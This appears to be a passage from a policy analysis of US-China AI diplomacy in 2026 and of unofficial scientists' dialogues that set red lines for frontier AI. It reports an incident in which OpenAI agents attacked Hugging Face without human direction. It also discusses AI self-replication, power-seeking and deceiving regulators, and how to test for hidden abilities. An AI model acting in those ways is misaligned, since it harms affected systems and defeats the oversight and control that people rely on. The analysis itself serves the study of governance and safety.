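The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. They agreed during the visit to hold a government dialogue on AI, but the agreement was easy to miss. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, lists what the White House announced in its fact sheet of 17 May and what Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters on 15 May. The lists include aircraft sales, beef, Taiwan and two new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI.

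The dialogue became public through officials' remarks. Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the meeting. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May, in answer to a question, that the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

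They described its scope differently. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, a danger from outside both governments. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and mentioned no particular risk. Neither said who would take part. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, which China did not confirm, and they took about eighteen weeks to start.

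The two governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two readouts and finds that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Americans meant competition calm enough for trade, whereas Wang Yi's version also required respect for China's "core interests", which include Taiwan. A May essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, named AI as an area in which the two countries should build that kind of stability. If Chinese officials agree, they may expect American concessions on chips or Taiwan in return for cooperation on AI safety.

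Early judgements of the agreement were cautious. An essay by Fudan University (2026), dated 25 May, credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for bilateral talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. The Chinese commerce ministry disclosed it on 24 September but did not say what the two sides had discussed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which is accurate because the earlier Geneva talks were separate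 from trade.

Unlike the Geneva delegations, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they also negotiate tariffs, and chip controls are a constant grievance between the two countries, so either side could hold up progress on AI safety to win concessions on other issues. Finance and commerce officials are also not an obvious choice to decide how to test a model or control a weapon.

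Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on the last evening, and China released its own list of eight outcomes the next day. On AI, the two accounts agree in substance but differ in wording. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and does not use Trump's term. The administration uses SI for all AI, so the name does not change the subject of the talks, but the discrepancy is a reason to compare any American report of a joint agreement with the Chinese text.

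The two governments described the purpose of the dialogue in almost identical terms. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as writing that the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese wording uses "AI" instead of "SI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised the next round "in" November. Both also announced a communication channel for incidents.

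Wang Yi claimed slightly more, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026): that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Other reports had presented joint prevention of misuse as Xi's proposal. It does not appear in the passages on AI that journalists quoted from the White House fact sheet, so it may be something Xi asked for and Trump did not refuse.

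Neither government agreed to slow AI development. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese side also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it did not connect this to AI.

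### The incident channel

The incident channel would make the most practical difference of anything agreed in September, but the two governments have explained very little about it. Bessent made it his priority at the New York talks. According to Stan, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Some observers compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

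Which incidents the two governments would have to report depends on how they define the trigger. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the trigger is a threat to national security, Washington could reasonably have decided that the attack did not qualify. If the trigger is misuse, which Wang Yi emphasised, the attack would not have qualified, because nobody had directed the agents to do it. Only a trigger based on loss of human control would clearly have required Washington to call Beijing. It is also unclear whether Beijing would have to report an attack on a bank by criminals in a third country using a Chinese open-weight model, or whether it would even know about it.

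A government issuing a warning could say only that an incident had occurred and was not an attack. This would address a danger that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised in May, that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other for a deliberate attack. A fuller warning that identified the model, how it escaped and which weaknesses it exploited would help the other country protect its own networks. But the government would also be revealing what an unreleased model can do and which of its own country's systems are vulnerable, so each government has a reason to say as little as possible.

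The channel would also depend on how quickly developers report incidents to their own authorities, because it connects governments but companies run the models. Neither government has said that it will require developers to report incidents for this purpose.

In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported reciprocal reporting of safety incidents but said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Beijing would therefore probably resist a list of triggers drafted in Washington, including one based on American ideas of national security. Like the other Chinese scholars in the newsletter, Cai does not speak for the government.

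The channel could provide evidence of danger, although it would not restrain development directly. A government would probably take an official admission that the other country had lost control of a model more seriously than a press report or a company's warning. Several such admissions might convince officials of the danger before either country was close to a decisive advantage. This would require each government to admit failures that it could otherwise hide.

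### Testing practices and the November session

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the new dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the incident channel as not yet set up, more than six weeks after the two sides announced it.

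In May Bessent described the dialogue as a way to keep models from non-state actors. By November he wanted to discuss how the two countries test their own models, which is closer to restraint. An exchange of practices would still fall well short of a testing rule, because each government could explain how it looks for dangerous capabilities without sharing results, and could release a model that had failed its tests. But common tests would require common methods, and the exchange might produce them. Chinese officials may welcome the idea, since they have reportedly proposed joint testing themselves, but Bessent spoke only of what he expected.

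It is unclear whether the session due by November took place. The two governments announced other meetings promptly. On 19 November, for example, the Chinese commerce ministry said the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither Trump nor Bessent is reported to have mentioned a separate AI session when describing the results of the Shenzhen trip. Reuters had reported before the trip that the leaders' meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which its September wording was loose enough to allow. China, however, had promised a "round", which suggests a meeting of officials with an agenda, and there is no public sign of one.

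### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The meeting produced the broadest claims of agreement on AI so far, nearly all in spoken remarks by Americans.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout contains one formal commitment by both sides, to draw up an action plan for a relationship of strategic stability. Global Times presents Xi's appeal for coordination on AI safety and for human control as his view alone. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, citing the same readout, reports that both sides "pledged greater cooperation" on AI, which makes Xi's appeal sound more like a joint promise than the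 Chinese text does.

Trump's description grew firmer over two days. On 19 November he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as wanting "at least minimum guardrails" and admitting that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo is a markets website, and its version of his APEC speech that day differs from most others, so its wording may be unreliable.

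The next day, at the White House, Trump said that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The statement was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. But at the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar interviewed by the newspaper, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Such guardrails might include warnings and bans on particular uses, but probably not a cap or pause that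 would let China catch up.

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times published both quotations in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broad version would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the narrow one might not, because a person could launch an operation and leave the rest to machines. Neither version specifies whether the human must approve a decision or merely observe it.

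VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with it but does not mention weapons. The Lima understanding was much narrower, but both governments published it, so either could cite it to the other. If a Chinese commander delegated an attack to software, the United States could cite only Bessent's interview.

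Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed in an interview with VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He said the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If so, a real requirement for human approval would reduce the advantage it wants, and China would be giving up more than it did at Lima. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

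The two leaders did agree on a text about nuclear weapons that day, in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows. The leaders could easily have repeated the Lima wording and added Russia to it, as Sun had suggested in May. Their reasons for leaving it out are not public, but the omission suggests that AI was not a priority when their officials drafted the text.

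### The commitments compared

In the table, "binding" means that a government would break a legal obligation by ignoring the commitment.

| Date and place | Commitment | Written or oral | Binding | Checkable by the other side | Limits development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Hold government talks on AI | Written, in both readouts | No | Yes | No |
| May 2024, Geneva | None announced | – | – | – | – |
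| November 2024, Lima | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Written, in both readouts | No | No | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | Hold a government dialogue on AI | Oral, by officials of both countries | No | Yes | No |
| September 2026, New York | None announced | – | – | – | – |
| September 2026, Washington | Hold another round of the dialogue by or in November | Written, in both accounts | No | Yes | No |
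| September 2026, Washington | Set up an incident channel | Written, in both accounts | No | Its existence, but not whether reporting is complete | No |
| November 2026, New York | Exchange testing practices | Written, as an American expectation | No | Partly | No |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Involve humans in major military operations | Oral, by Bessent | No | No | No, only a use |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Set "joint guardrails" | Oral, by Trump | No | Nothing defined to check | Unknown |

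During 2026 the commitments took on more ambitious subjects but became less formal. Both governments put the promises to talk and to warn in writing, but only American officials have described the pledge on military operations and the promise of guardrails. This may be because little time had passed, since diplomats often need months to turn a leaders' conversation into an agreed text. Another possible reason is that the two sides can agree on a text only when it requires them to give up very little.

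### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of modest steps argue that each agreement builds the trust and habits needed for the next. The events of 2023 and 2024 fit this argument well. The two governments' promise to talk led to talks, and six months later their leaders agreed on human control of nuclear decisions. In 2026 the governments held a dialogue in May, set up an incident channel in September, and reached an oral understanding on military operations in November.

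The gap between the two series is the main evidence against the argument. After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. A new American president took office in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China, and the earlier agreements did not keep the AI talks going. When the talks resumed, different officials held them in a different forum. The Lima understanding, the most substantial result of the first series, was not visibly a basis for the second.

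One gap is not much evidence, and because it coincided with a change of president, it may show only that small agreements do not survive a change of government. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue on AI, and the precedent of the Geneva talks may have made that easier to propose.

The agreements of 2026 could lapse in the same way. Liu describes the Beijing arrangement as bilateral, transactional and centred on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, but Trump has only about two years left in office. A pause would need to last longer than that, or at least survive an election. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level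 contact and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The military memorandum and the incident channel would support his view if officials were using them, but neither was known to be in use by late November.

Another argument for small agreements is that they can be useful even if they don't lead to larger ones. Governments need to set up channels before a crisis, because officials cannot decide whom to call, or what counts as an emergency, while an AI system is spreading through their networks. Liu similarly argues that regular contact through the trade and investment boards reduces miscalculation and lets each government complain before a dispute escalates. She adds that the boards help manage the rivalry but do not settle it.

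This defence is sound but limited. The incident channel would be worth having even if the two countries agreed on nothing else, provided that they defined an incident and answered each other's calls. It would help less with a late pause, when the two governments would have to settle limits and inspections within weeks while each suspected the other of cheating. Officials who had only exchanged warnings would have no experience negotiating limits or inspections. An exchange of testing practices would prepare them better, because they would already have discussed which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

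Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A joint text containing either the military understanding or a definition of an incident would be the first clear sign that the 2026 agreements are building on one another.

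## What scientists from both countries have agreed

Scientists from China and the West began drafting joint limits on frontier AI in October 2023, a few weeks before Biden and Xi promised that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. In meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), they have agreed that developers should have to prove the most capable models safe, and that no AI system should be able to do certain things. None of their five statements makes a general halt in training a main demand, but one of them, taken literally, might have stopped much of the frontier work of 2026. The talks are unofficial ("track two"), so no government has to act on the results.

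### How the dialogues work

Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who later founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the meeting, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now runs the series, usually with a local partner, and says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

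A meeting lasts two to four days. Participants discuss technical risks and possible rules, then write a consensus statement and sign it under their own names. Afterward, they often take the statement to people with more power. In Beijing, they presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

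In Oxford and Beijing, the signatories asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Gardels's article in Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, includes a version of the next statement, from Venice, that kept the one-third target for a set of international research funds. In another published version, the target is only "a significant fraction". The difference hints at some bargaining, presumably because someone thought a third was too much.

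The Chinese signatories are closer to their government than the American ones are to theirs. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists among them Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet from outside; and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state body that tests models and helps write standards. The chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed in Beijing. Most of the American signatories are professors or work for non-profits, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice. The lists for the first four meetings include no serving American official and nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek.

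### Oxford and the Beijing red lines

Nineteen people, four of them from Chinese institutions, signed the first statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). (CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is Russell's research group at Berkeley.) They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also proposed red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and all its copies, and wanted developers to show, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross them. They did not specify the red lines or explain how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, although they wanted registration to cover open-source copies too.

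The participants listed five red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets them out and describes them as a first selection. The red lines vary a good deal in how precisely an outsider could tell whether a system had crossed them.

Under the red line on replication, AI systems must not have the ability to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The same applies to building a new system of similar or greater ability. The wording covers what a system can do, so a model that copied itself to another server during a test would have crossed the line even if it never did so in use. An outside tester with access to the model could set up that test fairly easily, but self-improvement takes more time and compute to test. Because the rule makes an exception for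 human approval and assistance, it doesn't cover the situation that most worried the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors while engineers help a little and approve each training run.

The red line on power-seeking, that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", is the vaguest. An agent that gave itself access to accounts it did not need for its task would plausibly cross it. But people deploy agents to win customers or make money, both of which increase someone's influence, and the signatories did not say when an increase becomes undue. To check whether a system had crossed the line, an outsider would need records of what it did and an agreed standard for judging them, and the two countries share neither.

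The red line on weapons forbids systems that would bring a substantial increase in anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To measure such an increase, a tester can give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Outsiders can run these trials if they have access to the model and enough money. Testers cannot let participants finish making a weapon, so they must infer the danger from harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. They would also need to agree on how large an increase is substantial.

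The line on cyberattacks is probably the easiest to measure. It forbids systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". AISI's simulated attacks on company networks already show how far a model gets without help. Estimating the financial loss from those results is harder, because it depends on how well the real target defends itself.

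Deception is the hardest of the five lines to test. The signatories wanted no system to be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could, or would, cross the other four. Tests catch only failed attempts at deception, because a model that succeeds will pass, and its results on the other four lines will be unreliable too. To estimate how easily a model could fool them, evaluators can build models that hide an ability and see whether colleagues find it. A more capable model might hide its abilities better than these do.

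The list also includes both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves, a distinction that the World Economic Forum (2025) draws. The line on weapons mainly concerns people, while the lines on replication, power and deception concern the system. This matters for mutual restraint because a state can punish a person who misuses a model, but can prevent a model from copying itself only by restricting how developers build and run it.

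The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, which makes it stricter than its list of red lines alone would suggest. They would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", by means such as thorough testing or mathematical proof. For example, a developer could not build a model without showing that the model was unable to deceive regulators. When nobody can measure a red line well, strict enforcement would therefore amount to a pause until testing methods improved enough. The signatories also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules, which would put pressure mainly on companies that sell abroad.

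Some of the signatories probably did not intend anything so strict. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has kept developing powerful open-weight models since its chief executive signed.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the participants discussed what governments would need to enforce red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents, planning for emergencies, and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response decided in advance. Developers whose models passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to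 further training or deployment", which would halt work on that model until they approved it.

The Venice signatories also addressed how one state could check another, which the earlier statements had largely left open. They asked governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification methods that do not expose secrets, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. These methods might eventually let one state confirm what another had declared about its large training runs. In the long term, the signatories wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks", the most far-reaching limit in any of the published texts. They set no date for it and asked for better preparation first.

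The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was mainly about AI deception. The signatories of its statement wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They called for safety assurance from frontier developers, "global verifiable behavioral red lines" and research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future.

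The word "behavioral" narrowed the demand. Four of the Beijing red lines dealt with what a system could do or help people do, whereas the Shanghai ones concern actions that a system must never take. Under the new wording, a model able to copy itself would be acceptable as long as it never did so. Developers would find this easier to accept, because abilities tend to arrive with general progress and are hard to remove. Compliance would be harder to check, however, because inspectors can test an ability before release but would have to keep watching a system's behaviour for as long as anyone ran it.

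The London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mostly with people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year criminals, terrorists and even individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities. They considered biological misuse a similar but slower danger. Near the end of the statement, they said the cyber threat should serve as a warning about other risks, including loss of control, which had been the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier.

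The signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability above which a model would need testing before release and its release might be delayed. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delay particularly important for open-weight models, since nobody can reverse their release. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this recommendation would affect China's industry more than America's, and the Chinese signatories accepted it. For biology, the statement recommends requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders, and it recommends that developers of open-weight models filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

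Of the four statements available in full, only London names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. But it would have each leading country develop its own capacity to test models, with no joint inspectors. The Chinese version is slightly more explicit about cooperation. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese version they should commit to working together to prevent the threats.

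By the scientists' own description, AI had by then crossed or nearly crossed two of the Beijing red lines. They wrote that some frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which models gave people "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with the internet alone. This second case is less clear, because a protocol is not a weapon. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, although it is debatable whether the losses were serious enough to count as crossing a red line. Yet the London statement does not mention red lines, or the immediate shutdown that the Oxford signatories had wanted for systems that crossed them.

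The people who proposed these red lines responded to systems near them with a new list of precautions, even though they had given up nothing by signing and would have risked nothing by objecting. Governments would face much stronger pressure to decide that a line had not quite been crossed, which should concern anyone who hopes to build an agreement on red lines. A threshold that triggers testing and delay, such as the one the London signatories proposed for cyber capabilities, would leave less room for such decisions if governments defined it precisely.

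### Other unofficial agreements

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI in military systems since 2019, five years before the Lima understanding on nuclear decisions. Their dialogue concerns uses of AI in war and crises, so it is more relevant to bans on particular uses than to the pace of development.

The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, lists priorities for safety research. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as Microsoft. Companies that would never sign a limit on training can sign a research agenda, because doing so doesn't put them at a disadvantage to their competitors. Their support for the agenda is therefore weak evidence for restraint, but most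 red lines depend on tests that this kind of research would have to provide.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, is a petition for governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, have supported it. Weeks before the deadline, no such agreement appeared close.

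Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Yao signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This would be an early pause with stated conditions for ending it, but it would apply to only one class of system, and someone would have to decide which models were steps towards that class.

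### What Chinese scientists say at home

The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reasons to doubt that Chinese scientists sign such statements to please foreigners. Most of its sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The essay also cautions that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party, and that some may talk about safety to appear farsighted.

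Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain. He signed the Beijing red lines and, a year earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared. But he also argued that people should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. His academy has not produced much safety research.

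Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45-degree law" under which safety and capability should rise at the same rate. Read strictly, this is a form of pacing, because developers would have to hold back capability whenever safety fell behind. In practice, Zhou's laboratory has tried to improve safety, and it does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

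Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines’ intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was describing how hard it is to control neural networks, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

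Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, may be the most significant of these domestic voices because he briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, according to Concordia AI, he warned at the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that countries or companies that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Zheng had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety, and he is not listed among the signatories of the first four dialogues.

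At the same conference, Yao linked safety to local ambitions, saying that people could enjoy better lives if safety governance worked well and that Shanghai could become one of its most important centres, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. These scientists generally urge Chinese audiences to do more safety work, and seldom urge them to slow down.

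### The narrower agendas of policy scholars

Chinese scholars of international relations ask for less than the computer scientists do. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that talks to Brookings, wrote in May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. She proposed an alternative in Foreign Policy on 31 August, before the first session of the official dialogue. Her centre's bilingual version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. A joint technical group could compare testing methods and rules for releasing models, and designated contact points could handle emergencies.

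Xiao notes that experts in IDAIS and other track-two talks are already discussing many of these issues, and concludes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. As an example of why the countries need each other, she cites reports that an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that had reached Hugging Face. She does not suggest that either country should train fewer or smaller models.

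Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, wants mutually acceptable red lines for nuclear command and cooperation on many civilian topics. According to AI Safety in China, these topics include loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes, employment, climate change and public health. A dialogue could make progress on several of them without addressing frontier development.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most concerned about how cooperation might hurt China. She would limit it to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, and she warns that AI security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also objects to a closed club of a few technological powers. Her position would be difficult to reconcile with the London statement, because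 a rule that delayed open-weight releases is one of the restrictions she fears.

Some Tsinghua scholars hold views closer to those of the scientists. In April Xue Lan proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and share systems for monitoring risk, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that scientists in both countries can work out what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how to check it "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Even these proposals cover only how to establish that a system is safe, not what either country would give up if it were unsafe.

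Policy scholars are probably a better guide than scientists to what Beijing might accept soon, because the scholars' proposals resemble what the governments have since taken up. Xiao's list, for example, included an incident channel, an exchange of testing practices and cooperation against misuse.

### How far the talks have reached governments

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes, is the best-documented example of international safety discussions leading to an official position. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, traces its history to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. In 2023 Chinese experts attended the AI Safety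 Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These steps made the subject respectable in Beijing. Well-connected members of this circle then built CnAISDA as an organisation that could represent China abroad, and launched it in February 2025.

The association has increased the influence of several people, including Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, all three of whom signed the Beijing red lines. They therefore seem to have brought a concern from foreign meetings into Chinese policy, although the red lines themselves did not become policy. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. They thought the government supported it chiefly to gain a place in those discussions.

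They suggested the July 2025 Shanghai conference as an early test of the association's influence at home. The association did moderately well. It ran the conference's first main session devoted to safety, where an official of the state planning agency said the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation of that support by an official. The session also produced a new version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, with 22 signatories, up from 17. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those fields, and their published accounts of their practices remained generic.

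The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released at the conference is a closer match in content. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception, which covers most of the Beijing list. Researchers then tested eighteen leading models against it. The laboratory has state backing and co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue that week. However, the laboratory may have influenced the dialogues as much as they influenced it. Zhou had proposed warning lines and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, where two of his researchers signed the statement that introduced early-warning thresholds.

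Other links are more speculative. Chinese government officials took part in the Beijing meeting, "in a signal of tacit official endorsement", according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. FAR.AI wrote that the officials were enthusiastic about the red lines, but it was an interested party, and their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two groups in Oxford held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later the two governments announced the incident channel. The workshop's organisers may have influenced it, but officials could have thought of the idea without them.

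There is less evidence of the scientists' influence on the American side. Bessent's aim in May, to keep powerful models from non-state actors, was also the main theme of the London statement a few weeks earlier. But American officials had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks, and the scientists may have chosen the subject because they thought governments would listen.

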